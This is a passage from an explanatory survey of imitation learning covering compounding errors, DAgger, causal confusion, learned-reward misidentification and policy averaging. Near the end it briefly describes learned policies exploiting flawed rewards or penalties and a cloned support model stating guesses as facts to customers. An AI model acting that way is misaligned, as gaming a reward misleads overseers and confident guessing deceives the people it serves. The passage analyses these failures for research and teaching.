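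If a competent driver can correct any mistake almost at once, u is about 1, and the term uTε is 0.1 for the 100-step drive. With the ditch, u is 100 and the term is 10, as it was for cloning, because the demonstrator can't get the van out either. DAgger can teach a learner to recover only where recovery is possible. The value of ε may also differ between the two methods, because steering well from both the verge and the middle is harder than steering from the middle alone. A small network may therefore make more errors per step after DAgger than a clone makes on the demonstrator's own route.

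Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. In Super Tux Kart, a person steered around a track that floats in space, and a simple linear controller learned to steer from the screen image. Each of 20 rounds added one lap, or about 1,000 images. Plain cloning didn't improve with more laps, because the laps were similar and never included a recovery. Ross and Bagnell's earlier method, which gradually passes control from the demonstrator to the learner, produced a controller that still fell off about twice a lap after 20 rounds. DAgger's controller almost never fell off after five rounds, and never after 15.

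In Super Mario Bros., the clone often got stuck against obstacles. The demonstrator, a planning program that could also see the game's internal state, always jumped from further away, so no demonstration showed what to do right up against a wall. DAgger's learners got stuck too, but then received labels for that position. They eventually covered about 3,000 units of stages that average a little over 4,200. The gain was smaller in handwriting recognition, where the learner reads a word letter by letter and uses its previous guess as a clue. Accuracy rose from 83.6% to 85.5%. A wrong guess affects only a small part of the next input, so there is less drift to correct.

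The drawback is the time it takes the demonstrator. Twenty rounds of kart racing required about 20,000 steering labels for a single track. Mario required about 100,000, which was practical because the demonstrator was a program. People may also find labeling awkward, since they have to say how far they would push the joystick without feeling the kart respond. And the learner has to drive badly to collect the data, which is fine in a game that puts the kart back on the track but much less so on a public road.

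### When cloning is enough

For years the usual summary was that cloning's error grows as T² and DAgger's as T. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the gap is often smaller. They accept the T²ε bound and analyze how large ε will be after training on a given number of drives.

Suppose the learner chooses among |Π| possible policies, has n recorded drives to learn from, and can earn a total reward of between 0 and R per drive. If it minimises the cloning loss −ln π(a | s), then with probability at least 1 − δ its expected total reward falls short of the demonstrator's by at most

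8R · ln(2|Π| / δ) / n

T doesn't appear, but if each step can earn up to one point, then R equals T and the shortfall grows linearly with T. The older analysis had an extra factor of T, which made the growth quadratic.

Foster and colleagues remove that factor by counting drives instead of steps. The cloning loss is based on the joint probability of all the recorded actions, so minimising it finds the policy that best predicts entire drives. After n drives, the chance that this policy departs from the demonstrator *anywhere* on a new drive is roughly ln|Π| / n, however long the drive is, and one departure loses at most R. The older analysis used roughly the same figure for the chance of an error at each step, then multiplied it by the number of steps. But a longer drive also contains more examples of how the demonstrator steers, so the error rate per step can fall as drives get longer.

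In the example with the ditch, this makes the following difference.

| Expected cost of a drive | 100 steps | 200 steps | 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each error costs one step, error rate 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| First error is final, error rate stays at 0.001 | 4.9 | 18.8 | 70.5 |
| First error is final, error rate falls in proportion to length | 4.9 | 9.7 | 19.4 |

The result requires that one of the policies available to the learner match the demonstrator's exactly, and that the learner use the same parameters at every step, as a single network does. If each step had its own policy, the learner would have more to learn on a longer drive, and with a point per step the shortfall would grow quadratically again. The linear growth also requires a deterministic demonstrator. If the demonstrator sometimes brakes at an amber light and sometimes doesn't, the number of drives needed can grow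 with T², and in the worst case questioning the demonstrator during training doesn't help.

Foster and colleagues also prove that no method, including DAgger, can improve on their result for every set of policies, even if all errors are easy to correct. DAgger can still be much better for particular sets, and they expect interaction with the demonstrator to help in practice. In their experiments with a simulated two-legged walker and the Atari game Beamrider, they scaled the rewards so that longer episodes weren't worth more. The clone's shortfall didn't grow with episode length in these experiments, but it did in a task of closing brackets in the right order, where longer strings need a more complicated policy.

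The exact match is the condition that real systems are most likely to break. If no available policy matches the demonstrator, some error remains however many drives the engineer records, and its effect can again be multiplied by both R and T. This probably contributed to the cloned kart's problems. A linear controller that sees 25 by 19 pixels can't steer exactly as a person does, and extra laps didn't help it. A large network that copies a smaller one is much closer to the case that Foster and colleagues analyse.

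### Steering angles and other continuous actions

A clone also cannot match the demonstrator exactly when actions are real numbers. If the driver turns the wheel by 2 degrees, the clone might turn it by 2.001, and it will differ in this way at practically every step. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple example. A program that learns a curve from n exact points can get to within about 1/n of it, but the probability that it hits the curve exactly at a new point can still be zero. The clone's success therefore depends on whether these small differences grow.

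Errors can grow exponentially even in *stable* systems, where the effects of a disturbance die away exponentially fast, both when the system is left alone and when the demonstrator controls it. Simchowitz and colleagues construct a family of stable systems in which a learner can get its error on the demonstrations down to some small level, but its error when it acts is at least a constant times 1.05ᵀ times that level after T steps, up to a cap. The factor 1.05ᵀ is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200. The result covers every learner whose policy is smooth, depends only on the current state and adds the same random noise, if any, in all states. It holds whether the policy came from cloning, offline reinforcement learning or IRL, provided that the learner couldn't practise in the system.

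A toy example with two vans shows how a clone can make a stable system unstable. Let x be a van's offset from the middle of the road and u its steering. Van A's offset at the next step is x′ = 0.5x + u, so if nobody steers, the offset halves at every step. Van B's steering is reversed, so x′ = 0.5x − u. A good driver of A steers u = −0.6x, which leaves an offset of only −0.1x, and a good driver of B achieves the same with u = +0.6x. But if a clone uses A's rule in van B, the new offset is 0.5x + 0.6x = 1.1x. The offset then grows by 10% at each step, so an error of 1 centimetre grows to about 1.2 metres after 50 steps. If both drivers always stay in the middle, their demonstrations don't show which van the clone is in.

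The clone in this example could play safe by not steering at all. But in the systems that Simchowitz and colleagues construct, a policy that does nothing imitates the demonstrator badly, and no policy of the simple kind can both imitate well and remain stable in all of them. The result is harsher for systems that may be unstable when left alone, as a bicycle is at low speed. For these, they prove that in the worst case no method that learns only from the demonstrations can keep errors from growing exponentially. These are worst cases, though. Foster and colleagues saw no such growth in the simulated walker, which also has continuous actions.

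*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) explains why two common practices in robotics help. One is *action chunking*, in which the policy plans several actions at once and carries them out without checking the state in between. The vans show why this can reduce errors. Suppose the clone is in van B but plans four actions as if it were in van A, where the first correction would bring it almost to the middle. The first action is wrong and takes the offset to 1.1x. The other three are tiny, because they were planned for an offset near zero, so the van's own stability reduces the offset to about 0.12x by the end of the fourth step. If the clone had checked the state and corrected at every step, the offset would be 1.46x.

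Zhang and colleagues prove that if the system is stable when left alone and the action chunks are long enough, the error over the whole run is at most a constant times the error on the demonstrations, however long the run. The required chunk length grows only logarithmically with the constants that describe the system's stability. The policy has to carry out each chunk, because planning ahead and then revising at every step doesn't give the same protection. In a simulated task where a robot hangs up a tool, carrying out slightly longer chunks raised the success rate considerably. Robot arms often meet the stability condition because a fast low-level controller pulls the hand towards the position the policy specifies.

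The other habit is to collect more varied demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the demonstrator's actions as the system executes them, but record the actions the demonstrator intended. The noise pushes the robot slightly off course, and the recordings then show how the demonstrator brings it back. For example, they would show a driver of van B steering by u = +0.6x after being jolted off centre. Some of the drives should stay free of noise, because noisy ones alone would teach the learner a slightly different route. The method is similar to Pomerleau's use of shifted images, except that the demonstrator supplies the correct response. It also works in systems that are unstable when left alone, as long as they are smooth and the demonstrator can keep them under control.

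Adding noise takes only one round of data collection and doesn't require anyone to label the learner's mistakes, unlike DAgger. On one simulated robot, enough noise did about as well as methods that repeatedly return to the demonstrator. On a simulated humanoid, DAgger sometimes did worse, because its early policies performed so badly that the states they reached weren't very useful.

Another remedy is to let the learner practise. If it has inferred the right reward and has a good simulator of the van, it can work out how to get back to the middle from anywhere without having seen anyone do it. Foster and colleagues mention earlier work in which IRL with known dynamics, or with practice in the environment, depended less on the length of the task. The advantage comes from the practice or the simulator, since Simchowitz and colleagues' result also applies to IRL without either.

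### Language-model agents

Cloning is favoured in language models by the fact that their actions are tokens, so a model can match its demonstrator exactly, and by the use of one network for every step. But people don't write deterministically, and a small model can't always represent what a larger one does. An agent's own writing also becomes part of its next state, so a web agent that notes down the wrong price early on may rely on that note ten steps later.

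*Teaching Agents in Their Own Style* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) addresses drift in small open models that learn to use websites from a large proprietary model. The small model, or student, first learns to imitate the successful runs of the large model, or teacher. The student then attempts the tasks itself. The teacher reads each failed run, finds the first step that led to the failure, and rewrites the student's responses from that step on. As in DAgger, the corrections apply to pages that the student reached. But the teacher corrects the student's reasoning, plan and notes as well as its clicks, because correcting only a click would not correct the mistaken assumption that led to it.

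This created a new problem, because the teacher's wording was so unlike the student's that most of the training loss came from style and only a few percent from the actions that fixed the failure. Ishmam and Marino therefore have the teacher write in the student's style, and give more weight to reasoning that makes the corrected action more likely. On TimeWarp, a benchmark of web tasks, their students scored about 5.5 to 10.7 percentage points higher than students trained by cloning, reinforcement learning or other forms of teacher editing. Some of the competing methods also used corrections on the student's own runs, so dealing with drift can't explain the whole gain.

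When the teacher's probabilities are available, developers can use *on-policy distillation*. The student writes a response, and the teacher computes, at each point in it, how probable it finds each possible next token. The student then trains to bring its own probabilities closer to the teacher's. A common measure of the distance at one token is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence:

Σ π(a | s) · ln( π(a | s) / π_teacher(a | s) )

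where s is the text that the student has written so far and the sum runs over all possible next tokens a. If only two tokens are possible, and the student gives each a probability of 0.5 where the teacher gives them 0.99 and 0.01, the divergence is 1.6. It is zero when the two agree. This is essentially DAgger with a full set of probabilities in place of a single recommended action.

It also makes the labels much easier to collect. Training the kart took about 20,000 decisions from a person, whereas a teacher model can produce as many labels by reading 20 responses of 1,000 tokens each. But proprietary models often don't expose their probabilities, so Ishmam and Marino had to work with text alone. The teacher may also be unreliable when the student's text is very unlike anything the teacher was trained on, whereas a person can at least recognize that a van is in a ditch. All of this assumes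 that the teacher and student read the same text. A teacher that has also seen the answer creates another difficulty.

### Learning when to stop

A learner that can't tell what the demonstrator would do might do better to stop. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, study this for a learner whose new environment behaves differently from the old one, such as a car trained on dry roads that meets snow. The learner has full demonstrations from the old environment. From the new one it has only the states the demonstrator passed through, without the actions, much as dashcam footage shows where a car went but not how the driver turned the wheel.

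The algorithm keeps every policy that agrees with all the demonstrations, picks one to drive, and picks a small set of the others as *validators*. The learner stops driving as soon as the validators disagree on an action. On a dry road, all of these policies brake at about the same point, because the demonstrations determine where to brake. On snow they may differ, which shows that the demonstrations don't cover that case well enough to determine the action.

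Goel and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the learner rarely stops in the old environment and does almost as well as the demonstrator in the new one until it stops. If the total loss over a drive is bounded, neither the amount of data nor the number of validators needed depends on the drive's length. With a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, 140 validators are enough. The guarantee doesn't account for the harm caused by stopping. That harm may be small for a web agent that can hand the task back to its user, but a car has to find somewhere to pull over, and a walking robot that stops in mid-stride falls. The learner also needs recordings of the demonstrator in the new environment, so the method doesn't cover conditions that nobody has recorded.

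### What access to the learner's reasoning would change

In the case of the copied picture, the learner has information that the evaluator lacks, and an evaluator who could read the learner's reasoning would catch the copying. When ALVINN's van is half a metre off centre, by contrast, the problem is that the network has no example of what to do there. Perfect access to its computations might reveal that it is extrapolating, but wouldn't supply the correct steering angle. The person who labelled the kart's mistakes saw only the screen and knew nothing about the controller's inner workings. They could still teach it to stay on the track, because they saw the situations it got into and knew how to steer out of them.

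Drift is therefore a different problem from the evaluator gap, and it arises from training on recorded demonstrations. Direct supervision and adversarial imitation largely avoid it during training, because the evaluator scores the learner's actions in states the learner itself has reached. Either kind of learner can still meet unfamiliar situations after training, when the world changes.

Reading the learner's reasoning helps with some parts of the problem. Ishmam and Marino's teacher used the student's written reasoning and notes to find the first mistake and correct the belief behind it. A monitor might also notice from a model's reasoning that the model is unsure and stop it in time, but this wouldn't work for a network that outputs only a steering angle.

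DAgger can even reintroduce the evaluator gap. Suppose H uses it to teach A to draw, with A starting a picture and H saying what the next stroke should be. If A has begun to copy a painting that H doesn't recognise, H sees a promising half-finished picture and recommends the stroke that suits it best, which may well be the next stroke of the original.

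## The brake light: learning the wrong cause of an action

Even when a clone hasn't drifted into situations its demonstrations don't cover, it can fail because it responds to the wrong thing. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. Model A sees the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Model B sees the same images with the dashboard masked. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only B drives well. A has learned to brake when the light is on, so it keeps going if a pedestrian steps out while the light is off.

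The light is an effect of braking, but A treats it as the cause. The usual name for this mistake is *causal confusion*. Its telltale symptom is that extra input makes the policy fit the demonstrations better but drive worse.

### What the recordings leave open

Suppose the camera takes ten images a second, and the driver brakes for three seconds. The light is still off in the first of these 30 images, but it is on in the other 29 because the driver was already braking. The rule "brake if the light is on" gets those 29 right without any attention to the road. Only the few images in which braking starts or ends distinguish this rule from "brake for pedestrians". If the light came on in the first image of braking, no image would. Testing the clone on recordings kept out of training doesn't expose the mistake, since the light and the braking go together there too.

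Switching the light on while the road is clear would show whether the light makes the driver brake. This experiment measures what causal inference writes as P(brake | do(light on)), the probability of braking when somebody *sets* the light. The recordings give P(brake | light on), the probability of braking when the light happens to be on. The second probability is much higher, because a pedestrian who was in the road a moment ago caused both the light and the continued braking.

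Statisticians have methods for finding causes in passive data. One tests whether an input still carries information about the action once the previous state and action are known. De Haan and colleagues tried this on MountainCar, a simple task in which a car has to rock its way out of a valley. The demonstrator's action depends on two inputs, and the researchers added its previous action as a third. Taken alone, the two real causes carried 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information about the next action, and the previous action carried 0.65. Once the past was known, all three carried less than 0.03 bits, so the test would identify none of them as a cause. It fails because the car's previous state and action fully determine its current state, so the real causes add no information. Many physical tasks are at least partly deterministic in this way.

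### More input, worse play

De Haan and colleagues ran the same comparison on a simulated one-legged hopper, MountainCar and three Atari games. They trained two kinds of clone with the same architecture and demonstrations, but only one kind received the demonstrator's previous action, which in the Atari games appeared as a small number in a corner of the screen. Both reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations. The clones without the extra input approached the demonstrator's score as the data grew, while those with it needed many more demonstrations to get there or never did. In Pong, the clone that received the previous action predicted the demonstrator's actions more accurately but played worse.

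They also cite an earlier driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, where nobody had planted a misleading cue. A clone given its car's recent positions predicted held-out driving better than one without them. But when driving, it went little more than half as far as the other, with over twice as many interventions and nearly twice as many collisions.

Their remedy is to train a policy for every possible set of causes and then find out which policy works. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ sets, so training a separate network for each is impractical. They train a single network instead, hiding a random selection of inputs at each step and telling the network which ones it can see. Afterwards, each selection gives a different policy. There are two ways to choose among them:

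- **Queries.** The learner acts, and the demonstrator labels the states in which the candidate policies disagree most. The best selection is the one that agrees with the labels.
- **Trial runs.** The learner tries out various selections and records the total reward of each run. A linear regression then estimates how much each input helps or hurts, so the learner needn't try every selection.

On MountainCar and the hopper, a few dozen trial runs brought the score close to that of clones that had never seen the previous action, and the method identified the true causes. Querying the expert closed only part of the gap, but it used far fewer labels than DAgger, which needed hundreds for MountainCar and tens of thousands for the hopper. Queries didn't help in the Atari games.

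The method needs inputs that each describe one thing. For the games, another network first had to compress the screen into 30 or 50 numbers, and even 30 numbers allow more than a billion possible selections. Deliberately mixing MountainCar's inputs together lowered the score after queries from −140 to −165. Trial runs also need someone or something to score them, so the method again depends on an evaluator and is limited by what that evaluator can see.

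### Cars that never start and robots that repeat themselves

A car's own speed can mislead a clone in the same way as the brake light. Codevilla, López and colleagues trained clones in a driving simulator on up to 100 hours of driving by a program (*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, 2019). The clones received a camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command. In the recordings, a car that is standing still nearly always stays still in the next image, so the clones learned that low speed means no throttle. After stopping at a red light, for example, they had trouble starting again. Codevilla and colleagues call this the *inertia problem*.

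With more training data, a larger share of runs failed after the car had stood still, with no throttle applied, for at least the last eight seconds. In an unfamiliar town with unfamiliar weather and no traffic, clones trained on 10 hours of data completed 91% of their runs, while those trained on 100 hours completed 55%. The share of runs that timed out rose from 4% to 42%. In the training town, the success rate barely changed. All the recordings came from that town, so extra hours added many more images of waiting cars but little variety.

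A driver needs to know the car's speed to tell whether to accelerate, so Codevilla and colleagues kept the speed input but made the network also predict the speed from the image. This encourages it to use visual signs such as free road ahead. The change raised the success rate in the unfamiliar, empty town from 66% to 90%, though some cars still got stuck.

Wen, Lin and colleagues trace many such failures to one cue, the demonstrator's previous action (*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, 2020). A clone that sees several recent images can infer the driver's previous action. If the driver waits at a red light for 300 images and then pulls away, a clone that always repeats the previous action makes only one error in predicting the driver, but when it drives, it never pulls away. They call this the *copycat problem* and expect it wherever successive actions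 are similar and the clone can infer the past ones.

To look for it, they trained clones on six simulated robots. The clones received only joint positions from two time steps, so they needed the earlier step to estimate speed. They then used another network to predict each action from the previous nine. On every robot, the network's error was lower for the clone's actions than for the demonstrator's, and on the hopper it was about one-eighth as large. Some clones of a running robot never started to move. The extra time step still improved the score on most of the robots, so the history was both useful and misleading in these tests.

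Their remedy trains the clone against an opponent. The clone condenses what it sees into a short internal summary. The opponent receives this summary and the correct next action, and tries to predict the previous action. The clone learns to make that prediction hard. Because the opponent already has the next action, the clone gains nothing by discarding information that the two actions share, so it can keep what it needs to choose the next action.

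The full method raised the hopper's score from 293 to 1,086, compared with the demonstrator's 1,780. A simpler version, with only the opponent, scored 683, although its error in predicting the demonstrator was ten times that of the ordinary clone. A developer who chose between the simpler version and the ordinary clone by their fit to the demonstrations would have picked the clone, which performed worse. The method needs no trial runs or queries, but the developer must know which cue to suppress. Wen and colleagues report little improvement so far on tasks with camera images.

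### Is it really about causes?

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) rejects the causal diagnosis because the clone in these experiments sees everything that influences the demonstrator. P(brake | light on) is misleading by itself, but given the whole image, including the empty road, the probability that the driver brakes is the same whether the light came on by itself or somebody switched it on. With unlimited data that covers every combination of inputs, and a model able to represent the demonstrator, ordinary cloning would learn this probability and ignore the light.

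They argue that feedback causes the failure. A clone always makes some errors, and it tends to rely on whatever best predicts the demonstrator's actions. If that is the previous action, one mistaken touch of the brake makes the clone more likely to brake again. The clone then sees inputs that are rare in the demonstrations, which makes the problem a form of distribution shift.

The red light shows how this can happen even with unlimited data. Suppose the clone misreads the light's colour in 2% of images, and the driver pulls away in one image out of 300. When the clone is stationary and sees green, the demonstrations imply only a 14% chance that the driver pulls away, because a misreading is more likely. A clone that takes the likeliest action therefore brakes. In the next image its last action was again to brake, so it gets the same 14% and stays there. The clone has learned that drivers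 go on green, but it misreads the light too often for a green reading to outweigh its last action. If it misread only one image in 10,000, the chance would be 97% and it would drive off.

The two accounts make different predictions when every cause is visible, the model is large enough and the demonstrations cover every combination of inputs. In that case, Spencer and colleagues predict that the wrong cue loses its influence as the amount of data grows. They concede that no amount of data helps if a cause is hidden from the clone.

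Most of the evidence favours them. Some of de Haan and colleagues' clones recovered with more demonstrations. Spencer and colleagues cloned seven standard tasks with and without the previous action, using 25 demonstrations, and found little difference on most of them. On MountainCar, for example, the scores were −105 with it and −108 without. They attribute earlier failures partly to weaker training and unsuitable models. De Haan and colleagues also found that adversarial imitation learned the hopper task about equally well with or without the previous action in view. That method doesn't try to identify causes, but it trains the learner in situations that the learner's own actions produce. Codevilla and colleagues' clones are an apparent counterexample because they got worse with more data, but the recordings lacked variety and the demonstrator knew the exact position of every vehicle and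 pedestrian.

The remedy depends on the diagnosis. If the clone has learned the wrong cause, the developer should find and remove the offending input. If the problem is feedback, the developer can leave the inputs alone and correct the mismatch between the demonstrator's situations and the clone's. Spencer and colleagues propose to do this with a simulator and the existing recordings, without going back to the demonstrator as DAgger does. They use the simulator to measure how often the clone gets into each kind of situation, then weight the recordings accordingly in training. If the clone sits at green lights 50 times as often as the demonstrator did, each recorded departure from a green light counts 50 times as much.

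Let C be the largest such ratio, and let T, ε and u be the drive length, the clone's error rate and the cost of one wrong action, as in the earlier bounds. The extra cost of plain cloning is at most the smaller of TCuε and T²ε. With weighting, the bound becomes Tu(ε + γ), where ε is now the weighted error rate and γ allows for mistakes in estimating the weights. Weighting fails if the clone reaches places the demonstrator never visited, because there is no data there to weight. The standard benchmarks could not show the method's benefit because plain cloning already did nearly as well as the demonstrator on most of them.

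De Haan and colleagues also describe causal confusion as an effect of distribution shift, so the two groups disagree less than it seems. Spencer and colleagues seem right about what happens in the limit of infinite data. But developers have limited data, and asking a causal question such as "would the driver still brake if the light were broken?" is still a good way to find the inputs most likely to cause trouble.

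### Robots in 2025 and 2026

A clone has to infer the driver's reasons from the driver's actions, so recent work often collects more than actions from the demonstrator. *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot arm that learns to fetch a coffee cup from demonstrations in which a bowl always stands beside the cup. The arm may learn to go to the bowl, and then fail when someone removes it. *CIVIL* lets people attach markers to the objects that matter and say what they are doing. In a study with real users, this reduced the total teaching time, and the robots did better in new scenes.

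Where people look also shows what matters to them. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded the eye movements of people playing 15 Atari games and trained clones to concentrate on the same parts of the screen. Displaying the previous action as a number on the screen lowered the ordinary clone's score in all 15 games, from 734 to 263 in *Demon Attack*. Gaze training raised that score to 437, and improved on ordinary cloning by an average of 27% across the games with the misleading number. It helps because players don't look at the number. *GABRIL* notes that its method isn't designed for the copycat problem, where the misleading information lies in the sequence of images.

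A similar fault affects attempts to correct large robot models after deployment. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) leaves the large model unchanged and trains a small network to add corrections to its actions. Whenever the robot is about to fail, a person takes over, and the small network learns the difference between the person's action and the model's. In a simulated task of placing a soft pad, the large model alone succeeded in 57.5% of attempts. Adding a small network that received the large model's action as an input reduced the success rate to 40%, while adding one that received only the scene, the robot's state and the size of the planned movement raised it to 95%.

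Let h be the person's action and b the model's, so that the corrector learns h − b. If the corrector receives b as an input, it can subtract b exactly, and the robot adds b back when it acts. The corrector therefore has to learn h, the person's entire action. Guo and colleagues prove that the training problem is then identical to cloning the person from scratch, however much data there is. They call this causal confusion, but it fits Spencer and colleagues' diagnosis at least as well. Cloning the person would work with a large network and plenty of data, but a small network trained on a few takeovers can't do it, and it discards the large model's abilities.

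### Wrong cues in learned rewards

Direct supervision has the same weakness when a learned reward replaces the evaluator. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on about 52,000 comparisons between simulated robot runs. A program made the comparisons using the true reward, so the data contained no human mistakes. The reward models predicted new comparisons with high accuracy, but the robots trained with these models did badly.

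| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success, trained on learned reward | Success, trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the runs brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. If three runs end with the spoon 20, 10 and 0 centimetres in front of the mouth, "closer to the mouth is better" and "further back is better" rank them identically. The reward model learned something like the latter, and the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. In the reaching task, fast movement had been weakly correlated with high reward, so the robot folded its arm and spun. In all three tasks, the resulting behaviour scored higher on the learned reward than the behaviour of a robot trained on the true reward, so poor training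 of the robot cannot be the explanation.

Reward learning can therefore rely on a wrong cue just as imitation can, but the cue does harm in a different way. A clone's own actions feed back into its inputs, whereas a robot trained on a learned reward searches for behaviour that scores well, and so finds the cases where the cue and the true reward differ. Both problems can occur even when the evaluator is fully informed. Tien and colleagues' comparisons were correct, but the reward model extended them wrongly to behaviour that nobody had compared.

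Inspecting the learner's internals can help more with this difficulty than with drift. Tien and colleagues traced the spinning arm to its cause by measuring how the learned reward responded to each input, and removing the irrelevant inputs greatly improved the result. This didn't work in the feeding task, because the misleading input was the spoon's position, which the true reward depends on. Adding a penalty for straying from the training data made the result worse, since the robot learned to exploit the penalty too. Tien and colleagues suggest collecting new comparisons as the robot learns, so that someone can judge behavior such as moving the spoon behind the head.

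## The poisoned doors: copying someone who knows more

More data can teach a clone to ignore a misleading input, but it doesn't help if the demonstrator relied on information the clone never receives. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game of N doors. The first door has a keypad with a fixed code, and entering the code earns 1 point. The other doors open without a code. In each round, one of them, chosen at random, hides a prize of 2 points, and each of the rest hides a penalty of 2 points.

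The demonstrator knows where the prize is, so it opens that door at once and earns 2 every time. Across the recordings, it opens each unlocked door equally often and never touches the keypad. A learner that copies the recordings but can't see where the prize is therefore opens an unlocked door at random, although entering the code would earn it 1. With four doors, it finds the prize one time in three and earns an average of (2 − 2 − 2)/3 = −2/3. With N doors, the average is −2(N − 3)/(N − 1), which approaches −2 as N grows.

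Every demonstration in this game is perfect, and the learner copies as accurately as it can. The loss, called the imitation gap, comes entirely from context that only the demonstrator has. This is the reverse of the evaluator gap, in which the agent knows something that the evaluator can't see. Reading the learner's reasoning would therefore not help much, since it would reveal only an honest guess. The developer has to either give the learner the missing information or teach it to act without that information.

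### Why the copy is an average

Let s be the full situation, o the part of it that the learner sees, and π_D the demonstrator's policy. Many situations can look like the same o. The cloning loss, averaged over all of them, is

−E[ Σ π_D(a | s) · ln π(a | o) ] = −Σ m(a | o) · ln π(a | o)

where the sums run over actions and m(a | o) is the average of π_D(a | s) over the situations that look like o. The two sides are equal because the learner's probabilities can't vary with anything it doesn't see. The right-hand side exceeds its minimum by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between m and π, which is zero only when π equals m. The best possible clone is therefore the demonstrator's policy averaged over everything the learner can't see. Weihs and colleagues call this *policy averaging*.

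In the game with four doors, m is 0 for the keypad and 1/3 for each of the other doors. The cloning loss can't fall below ln 3, or about 1.10, however long training lasts. Always entering the code is the best policy available to the learner, but its cloning loss is infinite because it gives no probability to anything the demonstrator does.

In a second example, an agent starts in the middle of a line and has to reach a goal at one of the ends, but can see only a short distance. The demonstrator knows which end has the goal. Until the agent can see an end, the averaged policy goes left or right with equal probability at every step. On a line of 21 positions, an agent that sees one position ahead would need 81 steps on average to get within sight of an end, and 10 more to reach the goal. An agent that walked straight towards one end, and turned back as soon as it saw that the goal wasn't there,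 would need 19 on average.

Weihs and colleagues trained clones on a two-dimensional version and varied how far the teacher and the learner could see. The clones did nearly as well as possible when both saw equally far, but much worse when the teacher saw even a little further. A less informed teacher can therefore be better to copy, because it has to search and so shows the learner how to search.

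Their remedy, ADVISOR, decides how much to imitate in each situation. It trains an extra policy purely by imitation and measures that policy's divergence d from the teacher. The learner's loss then weights imitation by exp(−αd) and reinforcement learning by 1 − exp(−αd). For the choice of door, d is ln 3, so with α = 4 imitation gets a weight of 1/81.

In tests on the doors, ADVISOR earned 1, imitation −0.59, the usual combinations of imitation and reinforcement learning −0.17, and reinforcement learning alone, which never found the code, 0. ADVISOR presumably got the code from the teacher, who knows it regardless of where the prize is. In a realistic simulator where agents had to walk to a given point, ADVISOR succeeded in 88% of attempts, imitation in 77% and reinforcement learning in 79%. But ADVISOR needs a reward, so it needs an evaluator as well as a teacher.

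### Guesses that read like knowledge

The same averaging makes a cloned language model state guesses as facts. Suppose a delivery company trains a model on its staff's replies to customers who ask when their parcel left the depot. In 95% of cases, the staff checked the customer's file and named a day. In the other 5%, the file was missing and they asked for the order number. The transcripts don't include the files. If parcels leave equally often on all seven days, the best clone names each day with a probability of 13.6% and asks for the order number 5% of the time. Because the clone never has the file, it is right one time in seven when it names a day, but it sounds as sure as the staff did.

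As predictions of what the staff would write, these probabilities are perfectly calibrated. The trouble starts when the company sends one of the predicted replies to a customer. Let h be the hidden fact and x the reply. Since

P(x) = Σ P(x | h) · P(h)

drawing a reply from the clone is equivalent to drawing a fact at random and then writing what someone who knew that fact would write. Nothing in the reply warns the customer.

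The company could put the file in the prompt, but people rely on a great deal of information that no transcript mentions, and the clone will guess at any item the company forgets. A larger model won't help if it doesn't have access to the file. Differences in ability have the same effect as differences in information. A demonstrator who is good at mental arithmetic rarely uses a calculator, so its clone will rarely use one either, even if the clone is bad at arithmetic. Conversely, a clone with more information than its demonstrator asks unnecessary questions, which wastes time and makes it look less capable than it is.

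Reinforcement learning can correct the guessing. Suppose naming the right day scores 1, naming a wrong day scores −1 and asking for the order number scores 0. Naming a day then scores −5/7 on average, so asking is better. But developers often add a penalty, λ times the divergence from the clone, to limit how much the model changes. The best policy under this penalty multiplies the clone's probability of each reply by exp(average reward / λ) and rescales. In this example, the model asks 99% of the time at λ = 0.1, but only 18% of the time at λ = 0.5. The penalty discourages asking as much as any other change of the same size. A developer who lowers it to stop the guessing therefore also gives the model more freedom to exploit flaws in the reward.

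### Taking one's own action for evidence

A model that guesses may also treat its guess as information. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explain this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on recordings of the expert can't see where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. It then predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, because every box the expert opened in the recordings contained one.

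In the notation used for the brake light, P(prize | box 1) is 1 in the recordings, but P(prize | do(box 1)) is only 1/2. The expert's choice was evidence of where the prize was, but the model's own choice isn't, because the model chooses without information about its location.

In a longer task, this mistake can outweigh what the model observes. Ortega and colleagues use five slot machines, where the best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model tries machine 3 and it doesn't pay. This result should divide the odds that machine 3 is the best, compared with any other machine, by three. But if the model treats its own play as the expert's, the play also multiplies those odds by six, so they double even though the machine didn't pay.

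In one run, the model played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, although that machine paid only five times and machine 1 was the best. Models that treated their own plays as interventions tried more machines and mostly ended up on the best one.

A language model's earlier words become part of the text it continues. Once the delivery company's model has written "Tuesday", it may use that day to work out an arrival date, as if someone had looked it up. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the rest of the text reveals the hidden facts, and large when it doesn't and the model can't find out more. If the output then goes into a training set, the next model learns from the guess as if a person had written it.

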